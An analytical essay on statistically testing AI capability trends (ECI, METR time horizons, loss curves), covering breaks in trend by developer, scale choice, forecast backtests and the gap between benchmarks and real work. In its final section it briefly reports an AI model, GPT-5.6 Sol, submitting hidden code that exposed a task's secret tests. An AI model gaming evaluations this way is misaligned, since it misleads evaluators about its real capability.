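According to Techkoll, METR sees no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. This may be partly because loss leaves out much of what makes AIs capable. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* predicts the ECI scores of 19 reasoning AIs with public weights from their loss and release date. Among AIs with the same loss, scores rise by 6.9 points per year of release date, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight AIs improve. The result hardly depends on whether loss is measured on code or web pages, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's chart only reflects more training on code.

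Ivanov's result helps explain how capability could rise from 2023 to 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. It is harder to explain why ECI scores wouldn't rise faster when loss suddenly falls much faster, unless the other sources of progress slow down at the same time. Kinniment and colleagues at METR propose that AIs also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between this ability and loss has varied among OpenAI's AIs. They present this as a hypothesis in a research note, which received less review than METR's reports.

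The ECI may also have sped up without anyone being able to detect it yet. Suppose 13 AIs came out at even intervals over four years, with a scatter of two ECI points and a break in the trend nine months before the end. The standard error of the change in slope would then be 3.3 points a year. Ivanov cites Epoch's frontier trend as 16.6 points a year, so a 40% speed-up would go undetected about half the time, even if the date of the break were known. A joint simulator could run the observed break in loss through Ivanov's regression and measure how often the resulting ECI series would look straight. This would require assuming that a relationship found in open-weight AIs also holds for OpenAI's.

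### Separate developers, separate breaks

There is a similar argument about Anthropic's results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, interviews and the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but changing the method gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An estimate of 1.1 would mean an almost steady trend, which the interval excludes, so the choice of model matters at least as much here as sampling error.

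Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's AIs are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, with substantial uncertainty. The Anthropic staff it consulted disagreed about AI's share. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

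Some of the AECI points are public, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) refits them in several ways. A jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos AIs arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump with a smaller change in slope. dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

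#### One speed-up each

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) gives a different reading of the Anthropic break. The slope of the frontier ECI trend roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI sped up, overtook the other developers and became the frontier. Anthropic's AIs did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If both breaks had affected the whole industry, progress would now be four times as fast as it was originally, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore asks why the Anthropic break shouldn't simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving later than at OpenAI.

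A chart of the frontier can be misleading in this situation. In an invented example, developer O improves by 9 ECI points a year until mid-2024 and by 18 afterwards. Developer A improves by 12 points a year until the end of 2025 and by 24 afterwards. In mid-2024, O scores 125 and A scores 128.

| Period | Leader | Pace of the frontier (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 to end of 2024 | A | 12 |
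| End of 2024 to end of 2026 | O | 18 |
| After the end of 2026 | A | 24 |

Each developer doubles its pace once, but the frontier speeds up twice, first by a half and then by a third. The frontier's pace changes when one developer overtakes the other, so its first break comes six months after O accelerates and its second comes a year after A does. An analyst who looked for the cause of the second break in the events of late 2026 would be looking a year too late.

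To test this reading, the analyst could fit a model in which all developers share one break date, generate replicates from it, search for a break in each developer's series separately, and record the gap between the dates. In the invented example, with 12 AIs per developer and a scatter of two points, the two break dates have standard errors of about 3.4 and 2.6 months. Under a shared break, the gap would have a standard error of about 4.3 months, so the true gap of 18 months would be easy to detect. The test would be weaker with smaller breaks, fewer AIs, or a break very close to the end of a series.

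The same simulation can't explain why Anthropic sped up, because late adoption of reinforcement learning and AI help with research both produce one break in late 2025. The trend may differ afterward, since AI help could keep increasing and bend it further, while a single new method might just leave it steeper. METR gives some support to the idea that the company was catching up, cautioning that Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth could have raised the estimate.

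#### Stalled work arriving at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a similarly unexciting explanation for OpenAI's loss data. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Around March 2026 it completed an AI known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI then had a backlog of ideas and unused computing power to work through, and could make several large training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but regards it as the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

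This account and lasting acceleration predict different losses only after the backlog runs out. Suppose that without the trouble the loss would have fallen by 0.06 a year. Two years of falling by only 0.022 a year leave a backlog of 0.076. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI needs nine or ten months to catch up with where it would have been. Both accounts therefore predict the same steep decline until about December 2026, and no test quantity from OpenAI's series alone could distinguish them before then.

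Data from a second developer helps more, because if research had sped up everywhere in early 2026, Anthropic's loss should show it too, whereas a backlog at OpenAI should affect only OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it was already falling before then, while OpenAI's was rather flat. This slightly favours gw's account but hardly rules out a common speed-up. Because the two companies measured loss on different data, a simulator should compare the timing and relative size of the breaks, not the loss levels.

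### Acceleration depends on the axis

All of these arguments assume that equal distances on the vertical axis represent equal amounts of progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. A thermometer does, because a rise of one degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. A benchmark score can show that one AI is better than another, but a gain from 20% to 30% need not be the same improvement as a gain from 80% to 90%.

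In the 14-AI example, the steady line rises by the same number of doublings in both years. Measured in minutes, it gains 48 in the first year and 330 in the second, about seven times as much. On a scale that takes the logarithm of the number of doublings above one minute, it gains 40% less in the second year than in the first. The same 14 AIs therefore support describing progress as steady, accelerating or slowing, depending on the scale.

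The ECI appears to avoid this problem because its model estimates the difficulty of benchmarks along with the abilities of AIs. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, and interprets a relative change in slope as faster or slower progress. It also says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. Lewis objects that the equal intervals come from the logistic curve, which Epoch assumes for every benchmark. If the curves could have different shapes, only the order of the AIs would be certain. Suppose benchmark designers respond to faster progress by making tests that cover wider ranges of difficulty. The model can distinguish this from slower progress only because it assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness.

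For the same reason, Lewis doesn't count the 2024 acceleration in the ECI and in METR's time horizons as two independent findings. The two measures cover largely the same AIs, and designers build benchmarks to distinguish between the AIs available at the time, so the same artefact could appear in both.

The choice of axis doesn't invalidate a predictive check. A model in which log horizons rise steadily with normal scatter is the same model, with the same replicates, when written in minutes, provided that the analyst transforms the noise too. The check tests a specific claim, such as "horizons double every 4.3 months", which can be false whatever the right scale for capability is. But the result doesn't show whether capability itself has grown steadily or accelerated.

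Comparing breaks in trend across developers is also a partial test for a distorted axis. If the axis is stretched at some level, every developer should appear to speed up on reaching it. This may happen with the conversion from human time to difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found. Difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so steady progress in ability would carry an AI's true horizon across that range unusually fast. On the ECI, Epoch AI scores OpenAI's best AI of May 2024 at 128.8 and Anthropic's best of June 2024 at 130. The two companies were at nearly the same level, but on nostalgebraist's reading only OpenAI sped up. If the scale were stretched at that level, both would have appeared to speed up. A change in the benchmarks used in 2024 should also have affected both, though perhaps not equally if one company's AIs were better suited to the new tests.

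### Replicating a whole trajectory

Moss and Epoch compare growth curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. A predictive check of the whole trajectory would instead generate complete histories from each curve, from the abilities down to the published chart. It could go as follows:

1. List the AIs with their developers and release dates, the tasks each one attempted, and the rules that put results on the chart.
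2. Write down the rival trends, for example steady growth, smooth acceleration, one shared break, and a separate break for each developer. Fit each of them to the task results.
3. Draw one set of parameters from the posterior of one trend. Draw each AI's ability around that trend, with any effect of its developer, and don't reuse the abilities estimated from the real data.
4. Draw new tasks within their families, or keep the real tasks if only the trend is under test. Simulate the runs.
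5. Apply the real selection rules and limits, then estimate horizons or index scores by the published method.
6. Fit the trend again and repeat any search for a break.
7. Record the largest change of slope, its date, the gap between developers' break dates, and the correlation of neighbouring residuals. Compare them with the real values over many replicates.

Each replicate needs its own fit in steps 5 and 6. This would be very slow with Moss's Bayesian programs, but the analyst can use METR's faster two-stage fit instead, even when a Bayesian model generates the data. The comparison is fair as long as the analyst fits the real runs the same way.

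Before looking at the real values, the analyst can also use the simulated histories to check whether the data could distinguish the trends. The analyst runs the whole comparison on histories from each trend and counts how often it picks the trend that generated them. For the slightly curved series above, a test for curvature at the 5% level would miss the curve 89% of the time. If the same test found no curvature in the real series, the analyst would have almost no reason to prefer the forecast for 2032 over the one for 2029.

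## What a passed check says about a forecast

When a trend model passes the check, the real series of scores is typical of the series simulated from the model, on the quantities the analyst compared and over the dates in the data. Forecasting with the model also requires assuming that whatever produced the scores will keep working the same way.

The forecast interval that comes with a fitted line takes this for granted. In the 14-AI example, with a known scatter of 0.5 doublings, the forecast for an AI released $d$ months from the middle of the series has a standard error of

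$$0.5\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{14}+\frac{d^2}{775}}\ \text{doublings},$$

where 775 is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from the middle. Five years after the data end, $d$ is 72 and the standard error is 1.4 doublings, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of 6.6 in each direction. But the slightly curved trend from the previous section, which the 14 AIs could hardly rule out, is by then more than 1,000 times as high as the line. The interval allows for error in the level and slope of the line, but not for the possibility that the trend isn't a line.

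METR explains on its results page why it doesn't fit a logistic trend, which would level off. Growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any ceiling estimated from these data, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

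At Anthropic the process may already have changed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that the company's progress has roughly doubled in pace and works out how much AI must be helping. Suppose capability depends on training compute, growing at rate $c$, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, growing at rate $s$. To double the overall pace with no extra compute, efficiency has to grow at a new rate $s'$ such that

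$$c+s'=2(c+s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s'}{s}=2+\frac{c}{s}.$$

Cotra puts this ratio at perhaps 2.5 to 3, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, the square of that range. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses the necessary factor is now about 10. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

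On this account, the new pace lasts only while the help from AI keeps growing. If that help grows faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates further, and if it stops growing, progress slows. In either case, a model with one break and a steady slope afterwards could pass every check on the data so far.

### Other ways to test a model

Analysts have three other tools, which find different faults.

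| Tool | What the analyst compares | What it can reveal that the others can't |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive check | Real data with replicates from one fitted model | Which feature of the data the model fails to produce |
| Cross-validation | Several models' predictions with data left out of the fit | Which model predicts best, even if all of them pass or all fail |
| Simulation with known parameters | Estimates with the values that generated the data | Faulty software, or parameters that the data can't determine |
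| Scored forecasts | Predictions with later releases | A change in the process after the data end |

Cross-validation penalises forecasts that are too vague, but a predictive check can pass them. Suppose a model of the 14 AIs assumes a scatter of 2 doublings when the true scatter is 0.5. The real series will bend much less than most of the replicates simulated from the model, so a check for an unusually large bend will pass. But the model's log score will be on average 0.92 lower per AI than with the right scatter, or about 13 lower over the whole series.

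Left-out data can also expose bad error bars. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added uncertainty to an item response model of 12 AIs and 29,309 questions, then compared the model's probabilities with answers left out of the fit. When both the difficulty and the slope of each question could vary, the probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 18 to 26 percentage points on average, and ten times as much data didn't help. With the slopes fixed, the gap shrank to about 8 points. All the left-out answers came from AIs and questions already in the fit, because the model can't score a new question.

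Leaving out random tasks from METR's data has a similar limit, because each AI's other results already determine its ability. The fits by Nguyen and Fithian don't use release dates, so shuffling the dates among the 26 AIs would remove the trend without changing any of their cross-validated scores. Leaving out an AI from the middle of the series tests the growth curve, but only between known points. To test a forecast, the analyst has to leave out the latest AIs, as Epoch did when it measured errors over the following six months.

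Simulation with known parameters, often called parameter recovery, tests the fitting procedure. The analyst chooses the true values, simulates data from them, fits the model, and checks whether the estimates are close to the true values. This check would have revealed METR's accidental penalty on steep slopes. If the analyst simulated thousands of runs with a slope of 0.86 and the estimates kept coming out lower, the fitting procedure would have to be the cause. In real data, a shallow slope could be mistaken for a property of the AI.

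Analysts can also use recovery to measure the bias from errors that replicates reproduce. They can build such an error into the simulation, for example by overstating human times more for longer tasks, and see how far the fitted doubling time moves from the true one. This shows how large the bias would be if the real data contained the error, but not whether the data contain it.

A recovery test can be too easy when the reference answer comes from the model being tested. Mandujano Reyes tested whether a small, carefully chosen set of questions could reproduce the AIs' ranking on the full set, and found that randomly chosen questions did about as well or better. According to the paper, this happened because the full ranking came from the same trained model and question parameters, so almost any reasonably large subset would agree with it.

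Later releases are the only direct test of whether the process has continued, and they can be more informative than the original data. If the slightly curved trend is correct, the score of an AI released one year after the data end has a 34% chance of falling outside the straight line's 95% forecast interval, and the chance rises to 85% for an AI released two years after. The test for curvature on the original 14 AIs would detect the curvature only 11% of the time.

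A backtest imitates a real forecast by fitting a model to old data and scoring it on newer data that already exist. It gives an answer immediately, but analysts usually know roughly what happened when they choose which curves to try. A dated forecast avoids that problem.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The past stability of METR's trend has been a poor guide to its later growth. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that growth in 2023–2025 was within 11% of the 2019–2025 rate, in an exploratory analysis that excluded the shortest tasks. Their overall doubling time was about seven months, but by January 2026 METR's estimate for AIs released since 2023 was 4.3 months. The new task suite was only part of the reason for the difference.

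#### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI model would have at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, the 20th percentile about 15 and the 80th about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon then, at about five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the median because recent progress might have been faster than the trend.

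The forecast depended heavily on which trend was extended. Starting from five hours, a time horizon would reach 18 hours after 13 months if it doubled every seven months, and 41 hours if it doubled every 4.3 months.

Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. She guessed that the horizon on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

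The latest figure suggests something in between. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to the report, recent AIs, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and task lengths double roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon is 0.7 doublings past Cotra's original median and reached the 80th percentile with almost a month to go. GPT-6 Astra was already available in September, so one more doubling would bring the frontier to about 80 hours by the end of December, a little short of the revised guess.

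These comparisons are rough because METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks since Cotra made the forecast. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one outcome in five would land above the 80th percentile, so this result alone is weak evidence about how good Cotra's intervals are.

#### A fast scenario that arrived late

Other expectations were too high. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reviews earlier arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's estimates didn't pass eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

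Greenblatt also gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 and 210 days historically, which can be used for a small backtest. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, the historical rate predicts 4.2 hours for Opus 4.6, and the 2025 rate predicts 5.8 hours. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 begins at 5.3 hours, so only the 2025 rate seems to fit.

But the figure for GPT-5 comes from METR's old suite, and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the new one, where GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer. If we start from that longer horizon, the two predictions are 6.5 and 9.0 hours, both inside the interval. Switching suites changes the predictions more than the choice of growth rate does. Forecasters should therefore specify which suite will settle the question and what happens if METR replaces it.

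#### Predicting horizons from other benchmarks

METR usually needs at least a week or two to evaluate an AI, while companies often publish other benchmark scores on the day of release. In February 2026, one forecaster used such scores to predict METR's horizons for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster added four benchmarks to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, refitted the abilities, and regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on ability for eight AIs that METR had measured.

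The first fit put Opus 4.6 far ahead, largely because of its very high score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores. When the forecaster added it to the model, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose. GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had any new results. The two had only one benchmark in common, so their order depended on the estimated difficulty of tests that only one of them had taken. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, well above the forecaster's guess.

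The regression's good fit to most of the earlier AIs did not reveal this instability, but a simulation with known abilities could have. The analyst would generate complete tables of scores, delete the entries that are missing from the real table, and see how much the predictions change when another AI is added.

### Benchmarks and real work

Even an accurate forecast of METR's horizon applies only to tasks like METR's. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people have mistaken it for a forecast about work in general. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs. Naam compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI.

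At 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate for the same AIs and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also estimates that the best AI on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

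Naam lists three objections: the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and real workloads may include impossible tasks.

A lead by Anthropic could explain part of the larger ratios, which compare the frontier with two particular companies. It can't explain the factors of 33 and 41, since those compare estimates for the same AIs. Outsiders also can't check how Anthropic's AIs do on the company's own work, because it hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

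Naam converts scores on the Epoch index into benchmark horizons, and the February forecasts show how unstable such a conversion can be. But the conversion would have to be wrong by five doublings to account for a factor of 33. The choice of an 80% horizon may matter more. Moss's marginal estimate for one AI was only about an eighth of METR's 80% horizon. An error of that size in the benchmark horizons would cut Naam's factor from 33 to about 4.

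Impossible tasks could explain the whole gap. If a share $u$ of tasks is impossible at every length, an AI must complete a share $0.8/(1-u)$ of the others to reach 80% overall. With a success curve of slope 0.86, the horizons shrink as follows:

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
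| 19% | 33 | 1.7 |

If 20% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero. METR's suite should contain few impossible tasks, since skilled people have completed most of them. If impossible tasks are the main cause of the gap between benchmarks and internal work, that gap should nearly vanish at 50% success. The companies could check this. The short horizons would still matter, because a manager who can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible has to deal with the failures.

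Some of the gap may also come from how people measure human time. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. If a company instead counts the time of staff who know the project, the same work has a shorter human time, so the AI's horizon is shorter too. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It also warns, in its note on limitations, that some critical or hard-to-verify tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before automating them is worthwhile.

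A forecast depends on whether the gap is constant. A constant factor of 33 would delay any given horizon by five doublings, or about 22 months at 4.3 months each, without changing the growth rate. A widening gap would mean slower growth on real work. Naam's evidence for the widening covers only four months, in which the benchmark trend would predict 0.9 doublings. If individual AIs scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, as in the 14-AI example, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, so a single comparison of June with October is weak evidence about the growth rate.

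#### Why replicates can't measure the gap

Let $g$ be the factor by which horizons are shorter on real work. The benchmark runs $y$ depend on the AIs' abilities and the tasks' difficulties, written together as $\theta$, but not on $g$:

$$p(y\mid\theta,g)=p(y\mid\theta).$$

If $g$ and $\theta$ are independent in the prior, the posterior for $g$ equals its prior. Replicates have the same distribution whether $g$ is 1 or 33, so no test quantity can distinguish the two values. Drawing new task families doesn't help, because the simulator draws them from a distribution fitted to the benchmark's own families.

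Evidence about $g$ has to come from real work, or at least from tasks that resemble it more closely. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AIs on tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index. METR's November update also included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AIs designed evaluations for METR employees, who found none of them useful, and AIs did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the direction of Naam's argument, but they don't show how large the factor is.

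Randomised trials can measure how much an AI helps people without estimating a horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But speeding up a script is as easy to score as most benchmark tasks, so the pilot doesn't show how much the newer AI would help with messier work.

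### What to publish with a trend

METR already publishes its raw data and analysis code, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to refit its curves. For others to run a predictive check on a published trend, they need four things:

- The result of every run, with the AI, the task and its family, the human time, and whether that time is a measurement or an estimate. Where reviewers changed a score, the data should include both versions. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, such as submissions with hidden code that exposed a task's secret tests.
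- A simulator that generates complete data sets, including the noise and the correlations within task families, so that readers don't each have to invent the missing rules.
- The test quantities, in a dated list that the analysts wrote before computing any of them, with the results for those that passed as well as those that failed.
- The selection rules, in a form that a program can apply. For example, the phrase "far from the capability frontier", which METR used when it dropped AIs from the new suite, needs a numerical cut-off.
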